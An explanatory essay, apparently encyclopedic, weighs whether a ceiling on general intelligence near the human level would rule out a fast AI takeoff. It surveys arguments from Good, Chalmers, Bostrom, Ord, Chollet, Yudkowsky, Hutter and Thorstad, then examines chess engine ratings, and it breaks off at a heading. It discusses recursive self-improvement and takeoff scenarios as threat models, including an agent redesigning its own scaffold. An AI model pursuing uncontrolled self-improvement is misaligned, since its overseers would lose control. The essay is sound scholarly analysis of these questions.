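# Would a ceiling on general intelligence prevent a fast AI takeoff, and what could narrow superhuman systems still change?

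## The claim and the words it uses

Since the 1960s, researchers have argued about what will happen once machines can do intellectual work as well as people. One school expects an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve their successors, those successors are better at improving the next generation, and progress accelerates. That could bring a fast takeoff, a rise from roughly human-level AI to far greater capability or impact within months or less. The extreme version is informally called "foom".

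Other people expect machine intelligence to level off near the human level and conclude that no such runaway will occur. Many of them are still optimistic about technology. They think machines far better than humans in single fields could defeat aging, supply abundant energy and limit climate change.

The dispute depends on how a few terms are defined. General intelligence is the ability to learn and perform well across a wide range of tasks, including unfamiliar ones. A human adult, for example, can learn to keep accounts, mend a bicycle and negotiate with a landlord. A narrow system performs well in only one field. A chess engine can beat every human player but cannot write a letter. "Superhuman" means better than the best human experts at a given task. A ceiling is a level that a capability cannot pass, but the term is vague unless the writer specifies which capability is limited and what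 limits it.

### The view in five premises

1. General intelligence has a ceiling.
2. That ceiling lies near the human level.
3. So no fast takeoff occurs.
4. Ceilings in single fields lie far above the human level.
5. So narrow systems can still solve large problems.

Premises 3 and 5 are conclusions drawn from the premises before them. All five are still worth treating as separate claims, because people can accept either conclusion for other reasons, or accept the earlier premises and deny that the conclusion follows.

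Someone can, for example, accept a ceiling but deny that it is near human intelligence. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, grants that the laws of physics rule out endless growth in speed and intelligence, but thinks human processing is unlikely to come close to what physics allows. On his view, premise 1 is true but premise 2 is false, so the ceiling would not prevent a fast takeoff.

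Someone else might accept both premises about the ceiling and still expect explosive economic growth. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), a review of the economic arguments, reports that growth models often predict such growth by default once AI can replace human labour on most or all tasks. The machines in those models have to be numerous and cheap, but not cleverer than the people they replace. Conversely, someone who thinks each round of AI improvement will always take years can believe premise 3 without believing in a ceiling.

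The optimistic half also combines two premises that can be true separately. A machine can be far better than humans in its field and still change little outside it, because the field is small or because of a bottleneck, the slowest necessary step in a process. For example, a drug that a program designs in an afternoon still has to go through a clinical trial. Many merely competent machines might also solve large problems together, in which case premise 5 would hold without premise 4. Vernor Vinge's *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the essay that spread the word "singularity", has a gloomier version of the optimistic half. Vinge saw superhuman intelligence as the essence of the singularity, and without it he foresaw "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed".

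### Good's argument, and where a ceiling would break it

The statistician I. J. Good made the classic case for an intelligence explosion in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He imagined a machine that far surpasses even the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design better machines than people can, those machines could design better ones again, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good added that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

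Chalmers rebuilt this argument as a chain of steps, which shows where a ceiling would have to go. He uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. He argues that there will be AI, that if there is AI, there will soon be AI+, and that if there is AI+, there will soon be AI++.

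Whether AI can be extended to AI+ depends on the method that produced it. Machine learning seems extendible to Chalmers because engineers can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer. He does not see brain emulation the same way, because a more accurate software copy of a human brain would still be only as intelligent as the original. A sceptic can object that humans are at a "limit point in intelligence space", that they are on a local peak with no easy path upward, or that human designers happen to be able to build their equals but nothing more intelligent. Chalmers lists these possibilities and finds little initial plausibility in any of them.

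Chalmers's step from AI+ to AI++ depends on what he calls the proportionality thesis, the claim that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. He regards this as the most promising place to resist the argument, and diminishing returns are one way the thesis could fail. In his illustration, a 10 percent gain in intelligence yields only a 5 percent gain in the next generation, then 2.5 percent, and so on. If the halving went on forever, each generation would still improve on the last, but the total gain would have a fairly low ceiling of about 21 percent.

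So "near the human level" covers two rather different positions. A ceiling at the level of the best humans blocks AI+. If the ceiling is somewhat higher, it still blocks AI++ but allows AI+, including machines that outdo every living scientist without far surpassing humanity.

Chalmers also points out that the argument can do without general intelligence, which causes trouble for the view as a whole. The argument needs only a capacity that amplifies itself, meaning that systems with more of it are better at building systems with still more, and a link between that capacity and the abilities people care about. His example of such a capacity is programming ability, and his example of a linked ability is some specific reasoning ability. Premise 4 already grants that machines can go far beyond humans in single fields. If AI research is one of those fields, the optimistic half of the view implies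 the self-amplifying capacity that the sceptical half rules out. A defender has to explain why AI research is different, perhaps because doing it well takes general intelligence, or because the improvements stay inside the narrow field. Chalmers agrees that the link is a substantive question in each case, and finds it more plausible for the capacity to do science than for the capacity to be happy.

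### How fast and how high

People use "fast takeoff" for two things: how quickly something rises, and how high it ends. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, sorted takeoffs by duration alone. As Daniel Kokotajlo summarises the scheme for the research project AI Impacts, a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. The end point stays fixed, since each of these is a passage from human-level machine intelligence to superintelligence. (Bostrom's "fast" is therefore stricter than the months-or-less that most of this dispute is about.)

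In February 2018, AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed measuring takeoff speed by world economic output rather than by the AI's capabilities. By his definition, a takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. At 3 percent annual growth, output takes about 23 years to double. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 percent a year, so even a "slow" takeoff would be an upheaval.

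Kokotajlo looked for times when history broke the pattern, with output doubling in some number of years without having doubled before in four times as many. He found two apparent cases. Output doubled between 4000 and 3000 BC, having never before doubled in as few as 4,000 years. It also seems to have broken the pattern over the previous six millennia, around the start of agriculture, though records from that period are sparse. A takeoff that failed Christiano's test would be the first such jump in about five thousand years. That is a weak reason to expect a smoother path, since there have been so few accelerations to learn from.

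The two measures can also diverge. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* describes an economy in which AI drives only a small part. That part could speed up gradually for years but barely show in total output until just before it became transformative, so technology would advance smoothly while output seemed to jump. The word "slow" adds to the confusion. *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* notes that it has come to mean smooth, and that a smooth takeoff may well be over sooner in calendar time than an abrupt one.

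Where does a ceiling come into this? It limits height directly. Its effect on speed is indirect, and depends on where it sits. Bostrom's own formula makes this fairly easy to see; *Superintelligence 6*, a reading guide to his chapter on the subject, gives it as

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

where optimization power is the effort going into making the system smarter, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve by such effort. At a ceiling, recalcitrance becomes infinite and the rate falls to zero. Below the ceiling the formula permits any speed whatever. If the ceiling is far up, a machine could reach it in a week or in a century.

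If the ceiling is close to the human level, intelligence cannot rise far above that level at any speed, so a rapid rise is impossible too. That part of the step from premise 2 to premise 3 is sound, but it does not extend to machines' output or the speed at which they think. Chalmers treats speed and intelligence as independent, so a human-level mind running a hundred times faster would be no more intelligent in his sense, though it would do a century of thinking in a year.

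Progress could also be slow with no ceiling in sight. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) separates limits on the level of a capability from limits on its rate of growth. He thinks it particularly likely that each round of improvement has a minimum duration, which would hold back the most explosive growth long before any ceiling did. He does not find this very reassuring, because even a plain tenfold speed-up of AI research would bring a decade of progress every year.

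### Six kinds of ceiling

Ord also lists six places where AI might stop improving, roughly from the most fundamental to the most accidental. He does so to correct the habit of assuming that an intelligence explosion, once started, would continue until AI reached perfect rationality.

The first possible ceiling is a limit on intelligence itself. Even an optimal reasoner would have to run experiments to learn things, would meet chaotic systems it could not predict, and would lose some games. In Nim with two equal heaps of matches, players take turns removing any number from one heap, and whoever takes the last match wins. The second player can always win by copying each move in the other heap, so a child who knows this strategy beats any superintelligence that has to move first. Humans already perform as well as possible on tasks like this, and formal measures of intelligence such as Marcus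 Hutter's do have a maximum. But premise 2 requires most of the tasks that matter to be like Nim, which is a strong assumption.

Limits on intelligence for a given amount of resources are further off. Ord points out that the solar system has one of the galaxy's some 200 billion stars, and that expansion beyond it would be slow. If a mind with a galaxy's resources would be more intelligent than a mind with one star's, that higher level is a very long way off. These limits can't hold intelligence near the human level, because a brain runs on a minute fraction of one star's energy output.

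A hardware paradigm can stop improving before it reaches the limits of physics, since even the best possible silicon chip may do far less computing per unit of resource than physics permits. If one human-level system needed a whole data centre of perfected chips, going further would require more data centres or a successor to silicon, and both take years. This could keep machines near the human level for a while, but it would be a coincidence if chips reached their limit at just that point, and the shortage of computing power would probably limit the number and speed of the machines more than their intelligence.

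The algorithmic paradigm is a better candidate. Ord's example is the neural network, the trainable model behind most current AI, which even at its best may fall far short of what other methods could achieve with the same computing power. Elsewhere in the paper, he attributes much recent progress to training on verifiable rewards, which are signals that a program can check automatically, such as a won game or a valid proof. Where no such signal exists, he suggests, performance may plateau, and unlimited computing power might not help. Machines would then far surpass humans at tasks a program can score, but stay near or below human level at the rest. This is very close to what follows from premises 2 and 4 together, and it may be the most natural mechanism for the whole view.

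Training data could become a limit near the human level for a related reason. Ord notes that the available data lack a lot of information that people never put into words or that depends on context. Examples include how dough feels when it is ready and whose approval really counts in a particular office. A system that learns mainly from human writing has little left to learn from it once it knows what the writers knew. A system that produces its own experience, for instance by playing against itself, does not depend on what human writers know.

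Last, self-improvement may stall early because of some weakness in the AI that began it. Ord considers an agent that repeatedly redesigns its own scaffold, the software around the model that manages its tools and prompts, while the model stays the same. He expects some gains and then very little more. Such a stall could easily happen near the human level, because the process is supposed to start roughly there.

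The best support for Premise 2 therefore comes from ceilings set by algorithms, data and early stalls, which are also the ceilings people have the best chance of lifting. A new architecture, a new source of data or a different starting system might do it. Premise 3 requires a lasting pause at the human level. A long pause is risky, though, because if computing power kept accumulating in the meantime, the eventual breakthrough would have more chips to run on.

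### What to ask of each field

Four questions bring the argument down to cases.

- Where is the human level? It may mean an average adult, the best living expert or a well-run team, and a machine can be above one of these and below another. Chalmers's AI matches the average person, whereas "superhuman" sets the bar at the best experts.
- Where is the machine? The answer depends on the scale. Ord gives the example of a system that makes fewer and fewer mistakes: its average time between failures can grow without limit while its score on the test creeps up to 100 percent and stops. A flat line at the top of a test may only mean that the test has run out of questions.
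- What limits it? The candidates are Ord's six ceilings, a limit on the rate of improvement, and bottlenecks outside the machine. It also matters whether the limit is permanent.
- What changed in society? A machine may be far above every human in its field and leave health, energy use and economic output about where they were, and a machine no better than a competent professional may change all of them if there are enough copies.

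## Arguments that general intelligence stops near the human level

A ceiling could lie anywhere, so premise 2 needs its own arguments. Several come from *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*, a 2017 essay by François Chollet, who created the deep-learning library Keras. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early theorist of self-improving AI at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), answered it passage by passage in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). He aimed only to test whether Chollet's arguments rule out an explosion, not to prove that one will happen.

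### Whether any intelligence is general

Chollet denies that general intelligence exists. He argues that an octopus's mind is specialised in being an octopus and a human mind in being human, and that a human brain transplanted into an octopus might not last more than a few days on the sea floor. He supports this with the "no free lunch" theorem, which shows that no problem-solving method does better than random guessing when its performance is averaged equally over all possible problems. A mind could therefore improve on some problems only by getting worse at others, and nothing could become ever more intelligent in general.

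Yudkowsky accepts the theorem but thinks it irrelevant, because most of the problems in that average have no pattern to find, while the real world is full of patterns. He illustrates this with coin tosses. A predictor that treats every possible sequence as equally likely never learns anything. After a thousand heads in a row it still gives even odds on the next toss, because a thousand heads followed by tails is exactly as likely as a thousand and one heads. Laplace's rule of succession, an old formula for learning from such data, puts the chance of heads after M heads and N tails at

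(M + 1) / (M + N + 2)

After 150 heads and 75 tails, Laplace's rule gives the next toss about a two-thirds chance of heads. The rule predicts better than guessing when the coin is biased, and only slightly worse when it is fair. A person is more general because she can spot the repeating pattern heads, tails, tails, where the rule would only give heads a chance of about one in three. Solomonoff induction, an idealised method that can learn any sequence a short computer program could generate, is more general still, but no real computer can run it.

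So generality comes in degrees, and humans do not have the highest degree possible. Chollet's point about specialisation may count against premise 2. If evolution fitted human minds to living a human life, it did not fit them to chip design or particle physics, and a machine built for those subjects could do better. Yudkowsky makes the same argument about AI research, which natural selection never prepared anyone for.

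Chollet also argues that a mind's surroundings limit what it can do. Children who grow up outside human culture do not develop human intelligence, and he thinks a superhuman brain in a human body today would achieve no more than a smart person. Yudkowsky agrees that any mind needs some experience to turn a general method into a particular skill. But that doesn't show that a mind needs much experience, or that a machine would take three decades to gain it rather than three days.

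### A maximum, and how far away it is

Solomonoff induction favours simple patterns over complicated ones. A formal measure of intelligence based on the same preference has a maximum. *Can Intelligence Explode?* (Hutter, 2012) uses two games to introduce this measure.

In a world that consists only of tic-tac-toe, programs can learn a perfect strategy by playing against themselves, and no player can do better. Faster computers would make the player quicker but no more intelligent. Chess also has a perfect strategy, which is to trace every line of play to the end of the game and choose the move with the best guaranteed result. No computer could finish that calculation in practice, so programs can keep getting closer to perfect play without reaching it.

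Hutter also uses chess to show that an "explosion" can depend on the choice of scale. Suppose a program's intelligence I rises steadily from 0 to 1, where 1 is perfect play. If intelligence is instead measured as 1/(1 − I), it goes to infinity as the program nears perfection, even though the program plays the same moves. Hutter finds the original scale more plausible, since going from 0.999 to 1 on it is only a tiny improvement.

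For the real world, he relies on a definition he developed with Shane Legg: intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. The score of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(μ, π)

where the sum runs over every computable environment μ. V is how well the agent can expect to do in that environment, from 0 to 1, and K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it, so simpler environments count for more. The weights add up to at most 1 and no agent can score above 1 in any environment, which means that the total cannot exceed 1 either. Hutter calls the agent with the highest possible score AIXI. It would need unlimited computing power, so real machines can approach its score but never reach it.

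Hutter acknowledges that, at face value, this rules out an intelligence explosion, but the proof would hold whether humans were at 0.9 or at a billionth. He doubts that people are already nearly optimal at achieving their goals, though he can't exclude it, and he finds no good argument that humans are close to the top of even the biological scale. He adds that a tiny difference near the maximum might decide which of two agents survives or holds power.

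In the formula, each extra bit in an environment's description halves its weight, so an environment as complex as a modern economy adds almost nothing to an agent's total score. Two agents could have nearly the same score even if one were vastly better at designing medicines. So even if humans score close to the maximum, more intelligent machines could still make a large difference.

### Many dimensions, or one universal ability

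Technology writer Kevin Kelly offers five objections to the usual picture of superhuman AI in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, an essay on his website, The Technium.

- Intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" has no clear meaning. A squirrel can remember where it put several thousand acorns, which no human could do.
- Humans don't have general-purpose minds, and AI systems won't either, because engineers can't make one design the best at everything.
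- Cost will limit any attempt to reproduce human thought in another material.
- No dimension of intelligence is infinite. Every other physical quantity seems to have a limit, and Kelly wonders why the limit of intelligence could not be humans, or only a short distance above them.
- Intelligence is only one ingredient of progress.

Premise 2 depends on the fourth objection, which has the same flaw as the argument from Hutter's measure. Both overlook that a finite scale may still extend very far past human intelligence. Yudkowsky calls this mistake "bounded, therefore harmless" and points out that a supernova's heat is also finite.

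The first two objections are stronger. They make it hard to say what it would mean for general intelligence to reach a ceiling, which is a problem for people who accept premise 2 as well as for those who expect an intelligence explosion. But a machine could exceed humans on many dimensions at once, including the ones that matter for research. Trade-offs apply most strictly to designs with the same resources, and a machine could have far more memory and computing power than a brain. Kelly himself expects artificial minds to exceed ours in many dimensions, though he doubts that any one of them will do everything better.

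The physicist David Deutsch argues for a ceiling on nearly opposite grounds. He holds that humans are already universal explainers, able in principle to understand anything that can be understood. On this view, no machine could understand something that people in principle could not, and machines could differ from people only in speed and memory.

Deutsch may be right about what people can eventually understand, but his claim limits only the kinds of thing a mind can grasp. Minds that differ "only" in speed and memory could still differ enormously in what they do grasp. Kelly notes in his third objection that all general-purpose computers are equivalent if they have unlimited time and memory, but no real computer does. A proof that would take a person ten thousand years of thought is out of that person's reach in practice. Hutter adds that the line between speed and intelligence is hard to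 draw, since many programs make better decisions when they have more computing power. A chess program with an hour per move finds moves that the same program misses in a second.

### What limits neurons

A more physical argument starts from the brain. Evolution has had hundreds of millions of years to improve nervous systems, so the human brain may be close to the physical limit of intelligence.

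Brains made of neurons have physical limits. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, around a fifth of what the resting body uses. Neurons signal by letting charged particles through channels in their membranes, and these channels open and close partly at random. In a very thin fibre, a few chance openings can set off a false signal, which limits how thin fibres can be. Thicker fibres are faster and more reliable, but they take up more room and use more energy. Signals also have further to travel in a bigger brain, and a baby's head has to fit through the birth canal.

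Computer chips face versions of some of these problems, as the philosopher David Thorstad describes in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024). Packing more transistors into a chip means pushing more energy through it, until it risks overheating. The smallest transistors are about ten times the diameter of an atom, small enough for quantum effects to begin to interfere. Energy, heat and noise therefore limit machines too, but at different points than they limit brains. A 20-megawatt data centre uses a million times as much power as a brain. The fastest nerve fibres carry signals at roughly 100 metres a second, while signals in wires and optical fibres travel at a large fraction of the speed of light. Hutter wrote in 2012 that computers were so far from the limits of physics that turning the whole planet into the best possible computer would change the world almost beyond comparison.

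Machines aren't limited by the birth canal or the food supply, as human brains are. They also don't have to be developed the way animals evolved, through small changes that each had to be useful. Yudkowsky notes that this requirement is why no animal has steel bones or wheels for limbs. People have to learn everything again in each generation, but engineers can copy a trained program.

Of the proposed limits on brains, wiring is the one that applies best to machines. Chollet argues that communication holds back any complex system, so a brain with smarter parts will have more trouble coordinating them. A machine spread over thousands of chips has to move data between them, which takes time and energy. Yudkowsky asks why the same problem did not stop humans from becoming much more intelligent than chimpanzees. He also infers that the returns to extra brain size were increasing over the last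 few million years, because bigger brains have drawbacks and natural selection would not have kept enlarging the human brain unless the benefits kept outweighing them. This is evidence about our ancestors, and he grants that the underlying scaling laws are complicated to work out, but it is hard to reconcile with a general rule that coordination stops minds at about our level.

### What very able people achieve

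Chollet also argues that if the quality of a brain determined what it could do, people with extraordinarily high IQs would solve problems nobody else could and take over the world. He says this doesn't happen. Yudkowsky quotes a reply from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who offers von Neumann, Newton and Einstein as counterexamples.

Some systematic evidence favours Aaronson. The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, an American project that follows people who did exceptionally well on mathematics tests as children, has found that even within the top 1 percent of ability, the highest scorers go on to earn more doctorates and patents than the lowest. This suggests that extra ability remains useful well above the level at which most people would stop noticing differences between clever children.

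Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol (2023) seemed to find the opposite in *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners*, which compared the wages of 59,000 Swedish men with their scores on a compulsory test for military conscripts. Ability and wages rose together over most of the range, but above about €60,000 a year average ability levelled off at one standard deviation above the mean, and the top 1 percent of earners scored slightly worse than the men just below them. The pattern for occupational prestige was similar but weaker. According to Linköping University (2023), where Keuschnigg works, differences in prestige among accountants, doctors, judges and members of parliament were unrelated to their cognitive ability.

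The Swedish result is open to dispute. *Notes on the shape of the ability earnings relation* finds that the relationship between ability and earnings gets steeper near the top, both for the earnings of able people and for the ability of high earners. The University of Amsterdam (2023), where Bol works, notes that the study covered only men in Sweden and only their cognitive skills, and that luck and social background probably matter a lot for top wages.

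Even if the plateau is real, it can't be a ceiling on human ability, let alone a machine's, because it lies one standard deviation above the mean. That is roughly the 84th percentile, so about one man in six scores higher. The plateau describes who earns very high pay in the Swedish labour market. The American project followed people of high ability to see what they achieved, whereas Keuschnigg and his colleagues took people with high pay and looked back at their ability. Both findings can be true if ability helps people do more and luck determines which of the fairly able become rich.

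Neither result is much evidence about minds outside the human range, which Yudkowsky argues is very narrow. If a new mental ability needed ten genes, each carried by half the population, only about one person in a thousand would have all ten, too few for natural selection to favour those genes strongly. Complex mental machinery therefore has to be nearly universal in a species. Einstein's brain had the same basic equipment as everyone else's, and it was not a hundred times larger or ten thousand times faster. Studying even the cleverest chimpanzees would not have suggested that a related species would walk on the Moon.

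### Progress by civilisations

Chollet's last argument is that no single human can build an AI. Civilisation does it, using billions of brains and tools accumulated over thousands of years. He thinks a superhuman AI would be no more able than a single human to build its own successor alone. It would instead join civilisation, which would keep improving at roughly its current pace.

Yudkowsky answers with the example of the board game Go. Human players built up their knowledge of the game over many generations. In 2017 the program AlphaGo Zero started with none of that knowledge and surpassed it after three days of playing against itself. He also cites a chess game in which the world champion Garry Kasparov, playing alone, beat thousands of opponents who coordinated in an online forum. Large groups of people combine their thinking rather badly, so a machine might match a civilisation with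 much less than its total brainpower.

This disproves any general rule that a single system can't outdo humanity's collective effort. It is harder to say whether AI research is an exception. A Go program can play millions of games against itself and gets the result of each one immediately. Kelly's fifth objection is that most science isn't like this. He calls the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds progress back "thinkism". Cells grow at their own pace, physicists need a collider to learn about new particles, and he thinks building better minds also takes experiments and trial and error. Yudkowsky partly allows for this. He guesses that if AI researchers' brains ran a thousand times faster while their computers stayed the same, progress might speed up only fiftyfold. Both numbers are illustrations, but even a much smaller gain would contradict Chollet's claim that our brains were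 never a significant bottleneck in designing AI.

Chollet's argument from the history of science is stronger. He says that physics did not advance more in 1950–2000 than in 1900–1950, although it had far more people and better tools. Yudkowsky broadly agrees about recent history but blames human bureaucracies, which he would not expect to hamper a single unified machine. He offers little evidence that bureaucracy is the cause. The other explanation is that the problems get harder, and a machine would face those harder problems too.

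### Thorstad's case against explosive growth

Thorstad builds on this second explanation. He gives five reasons to doubt that self-improving AI will go through a sustained period of accelerating growth until it is orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. He grants for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence, and he doesn't claim that there is a ceiling just above it.

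1. The claim is extraordinary, so it needs extraordinary evidence. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18.
2. Good ideas become harder to find. A billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. Keeping up Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, took a huge increase in research between 1971 and 2014, because research productivity fell eighteenfold.
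3. One bottleneck can slow the whole process. If nine-tenths of an algorithm can be sped up and the rest can't, the whole algorithm becomes at most ten times faster.
4. Growth runs into physical constraints, such as heat, the size of atoms and the cost of factories.
5. Intelligence grows more slowly than the resources behind it. Exponential increases in computing power have brought at best linear gains in chess and Go ratings, protein folding and weather prediction.

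Thorstad concludes that defenders of the hypothesis carry a heavy burden of proof and that neither Chalmers nor Bostrom has met it. Chalmers's main evidence for his proportionality thesis is that Alan Turing, who was somewhat more gifted than the average person, helped design the computer. Thorstad replies that this is a single example from the beginning of a field, when discoveries are easiest to make. Bostrom's model assumes that computing capacity has doubled every 18 months with roughly constant effort, but the effort rose enormously. The published paper calls the growth assumptions "undersupported", while Thorstad's 2022 working paper of the same name used the stronger word "implausible".

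The claim seems less extraordinary than Thorstad's first point suggests when compared with past jumps in economic growth. Hutter quotes the economist Robin Hanson, who estimates that the world economy doubled every 250,000 years before farming, every 900 years in the agricultural era and about every 15 years since the Industrial Revolution. But three eras are few data points, and faster economic growth is not the same as growth in intelligence.

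Diminishing returns to research don't by themselves rule out an intelligence explosion, because more capable systems would also increase the amount of research. If each doubling of capability takes twice as much research as the last but quadruples the rate of research, each doubling takes half as long as the one before. Thorstad recognizes this and cites growth models that include diminishing returns. The dispute is about the actual size of these two effects. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes the evidence as mixed, with some of it suggesting that returns to software research could be high enough for runaway growth. It also reports the economist William Nordhaus's conclusion, from tests on economic data, that economic growth of 20 percent a year is at least a century away.

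The third and fourth reasons limit growth but don't necessarily make it small. Chollet takes a similar view of bottlenecks in AI Podcast's *Scientific Progress is Not Exponential*. He accepts that self-improvement is real but expects each improved part to leave another part limiting the system. In Thorstad's own example, the algorithm still becomes up to ten times faster, and Ord found even a tenfold speed-up of AI research worrying. People also work around bottlenecks, and Yudkowsky points out that the world economy did not stop growing when some particular input ran short.

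On the fifth reason, whether growth is linear depends on the scale, as Hutter's chess example showed. Every 400 Elo points a player gains multiply their odds against a fixed opponent by ten, so a steady rise in Elo means an exponential rise in those odds. Thorstad can fairly ask which scale tracks intelligence, but nobody has a settled answer, so a straight line on an Elo chart is weak evidence that intelligence itself is growing slowly.

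Other philosophers have responded by defending a weaker claim. *Rebooting the singularity*, a paper that Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought co-wrote, separates a weak version of the hypothesis from a strong one and argues that the weak version is much easier to support and nearly as worrying for safety. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* similarly argues that the most extreme takeoffs are highly improbable, but that self-improvement could still change AI capabilities within a short time in ways that matter for safety. Thorstad's argument is weakest against these more modest claims. He allows that diminishing returns may not seriously threaten research that goes only "a hop, skip or jump beyond current knowledge". An AI that starts near human level might need to improve only that much to surpass the best human experts.

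## Chess and Go: machines above humans where perfect play sets a limit

Board games give the clearest cases of machines far surpassing the best human experts. They also have an undisputed ceiling, since a player who never makes a mistake cannot improve. In *Is Intelligence Asymptotic?*, the novelist Hugh Howey takes chess as a hint about intelligence in general. He argues that after chess engines passed humans, their improvement slowed near a rating somewhere over 3,500. He thinks computers will probably hit a limit similar to ours "at some multiple beyond us". Whether chess supports this depends on what a rating measures and why the engines' improvement slowed.

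### What a rating measures

The Elo system, named after its inventor Arpad Elo, predicts results from the difference d between two players' ratings. A win is worth one point and a draw half a point, and the stronger player's expected score per game is

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A player rated 700 points above an opponent has an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(−700/400)) = 1/1.018, or about 98 points from 100 games.

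After each game, both ratings move towards the result. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on game-playing programs, gives the rule as

new rating = old rating + K × (actual score − expected score)

where K is the largest possible change, typically 16 points for masters and 32 for weak players. A master with a 700-point lead gains about 0.3 points by winning and loses almost 16 by losing.

Magnus Carlsen reached the highest human rating, 2882, in May 2014, as Kenneth Regan notes in *Rating Computer Science Via Chess*. The strongest chess program, Stockfish, was rated 3792 in May 2026 on the blitz list of CCRL (2026), a group that tests chess programs by playing them against each other. Taken at face value, the 910-point gap means that Carlsen at his best would draw about one game in a hundred and lose the rest.

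But it can't be taken at face value. *Giraffe* (2015), on a self-taught chess program, points out that ratings are comparable only within one pool of players, and that humans and engines have played too few official games to link their pools. Stockfish's *Frequently Asked Questions* calls a rating on the human scale "virtually impossible", because people no longer get the draws and wins needed to measure it. Ratings differ even between lists from the same testers. Stockfish 18 had 4103 points on the list for Fischer Random chess, which shuffles the starting position, in *The latest CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (28th February)* (2026). It had 3827 on a list for another shuffled variant, in Graham Banks's *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (18th July)*.

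The size of the gap is therefore uncertain, but machines are clearly stronger than humans. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov by 3.5 points to 2.5 in 1997. In Regan's table of later events, the engine Hydra scored 5.5 out of 6 against the grandmaster Michael Adams in 2005, and by 2009 a program running on a pocket device scored 9.5 out of 10 in a tournament against humans.

### Linear, exponential or flat

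*On the Impact of Information Technologies on Society* (2012) offers an explanation for the straight line in chess ratings that Thorstad pointed to. The number of possible continuations grows exponentially with the number of moves an engine looks ahead, so exponentially faster computers extend how far it can look ahead only linearly.

But the line is straight only on the Elo scale. In the model behind Elo ratings, the odds that one player beats another are the ratio of their strengths. An Elo rating is the logarithm of a player's strength, multiplied and shifted to fit an older chess scale, so an engine that gains 50 Elo points every year also raises its odds against a fixed opponent by a third every year. Ord argues that it is therefore unclear whether progress in chess is best described as linear or exponential.

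The same progress looks like a plateau on a third scale, an engine's score against the human champion. An engine rated 800 points above Carlsen would score 99 percent against him, and one rated 1,200 points above him would score 99.9 percent. That difference would hardly show on a chart, although the newer engine would score about 91 percent against the older one.

A plateau can still be real. Ord calls two measures "similar" if neither can grow without bound unless the other does too. Elo and strength are similar, so if Elo stopped rising, strength would have stopped as well. The percentage score is not similar to either, because it can't go above 100. Howey's claim is about Elo, so it can't be dismissed as a product of the chosen scale.

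So far, though, chess engines have kept improving. Stockfish's developers measured a gain of up to 46 Elo points for version 18 over version 17, and up to 44 for version 19 over version 18. Engines often gain less against a mix of opponents than against their own predecessors, so the improvement on public rating lists may be smaller. Still, the best engines are now rated well above 3,500 on the main lists.

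### Why chess has a ceiling

If neither side makes a mistake, every chess position is a win, a draw or a loss for the player to move. Computers have worked out which for positions with up to seven pieces. According to Regan, the resulting tables take up 140 terabytes and include a forced win that lasts 545 moves. The tables make perfect play possible in these positions, but it can be very hard for people. In 1978, the computer scientist Ken Thompson challenged the grandmaster Walter Browne to win with king and queen against king and rook, an ending that experts thought they understood, while a computer defended from a complete table. Browne failed the first time. After extensive study, he succeeded on move 50, the last one the rules allowed.

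Nobody has a table of perfect play for the full game, but almost everyone who studies chess believes that perfect play leads to a draw. That would limit how high a rating can go. If a strong engine can draw a fair share of its games against any opponent, no opponent can score near 100 percent against it, and the Elo formula converts that share into a maximum rating lead over the engine.

Draws become common among the strongest engines. Forty-six percent of CCRL's blitz games end in draws, even though they include many weak programs. In Ed Schröder's *Stockfish 18 for STC Rating List* (2026), Obsidian 16, one of the top engines, drew 67 percent of almost 69,000 games. Organisers of engine tournaments now choose lopsided openings and have each engine play both sides, because balanced openings would produce little except draws.

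Extra thinking time also helps less and less. Thompson found that his program Belle gained about 200 Elo points for each extra half-move of search, but he and Joe Condon later found smaller gains beyond seven half-moves. *The New Chess World Champion*, written nearly 18 years after Deep Blue's victory, reports that experts' estimate of the gain from doubling an engine's speed had fallen from 50 points to about 30 in a decade. In *Stockfish and Lc0, test at different number of nodes*, a series of more than 110,000 games, the gain from each doubling shrank almost to zero. The smallest gains are the least certain, because the tester played only a few hundred games at the highest setting.

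Forecasters have misjudged diminishing returns before. In 1990, the chess programmer Hans Berliner and colleagues concluded from experiments in which programs played themselves that deeper search without more chess knowledge would not reach world-championship level in the foreseeable future. The team behind Deep Thought, the forerunner of Deep Blue, predicted that deeper search would bring a rating of 3400. Regan judges that Deep Blue's strength fell between the two forecasts. It was far below 3400, but it beat the world champion seven years after Berliner's paper. Returns did diminish, as Berliner had found, but deeper search still improved play at the human level. Better software helped too. Regan cites an experiment in which a current engine on a smartphone easily beat a ten-year-old engine running on hardware fifty times faster.

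### Estimates of perfect play

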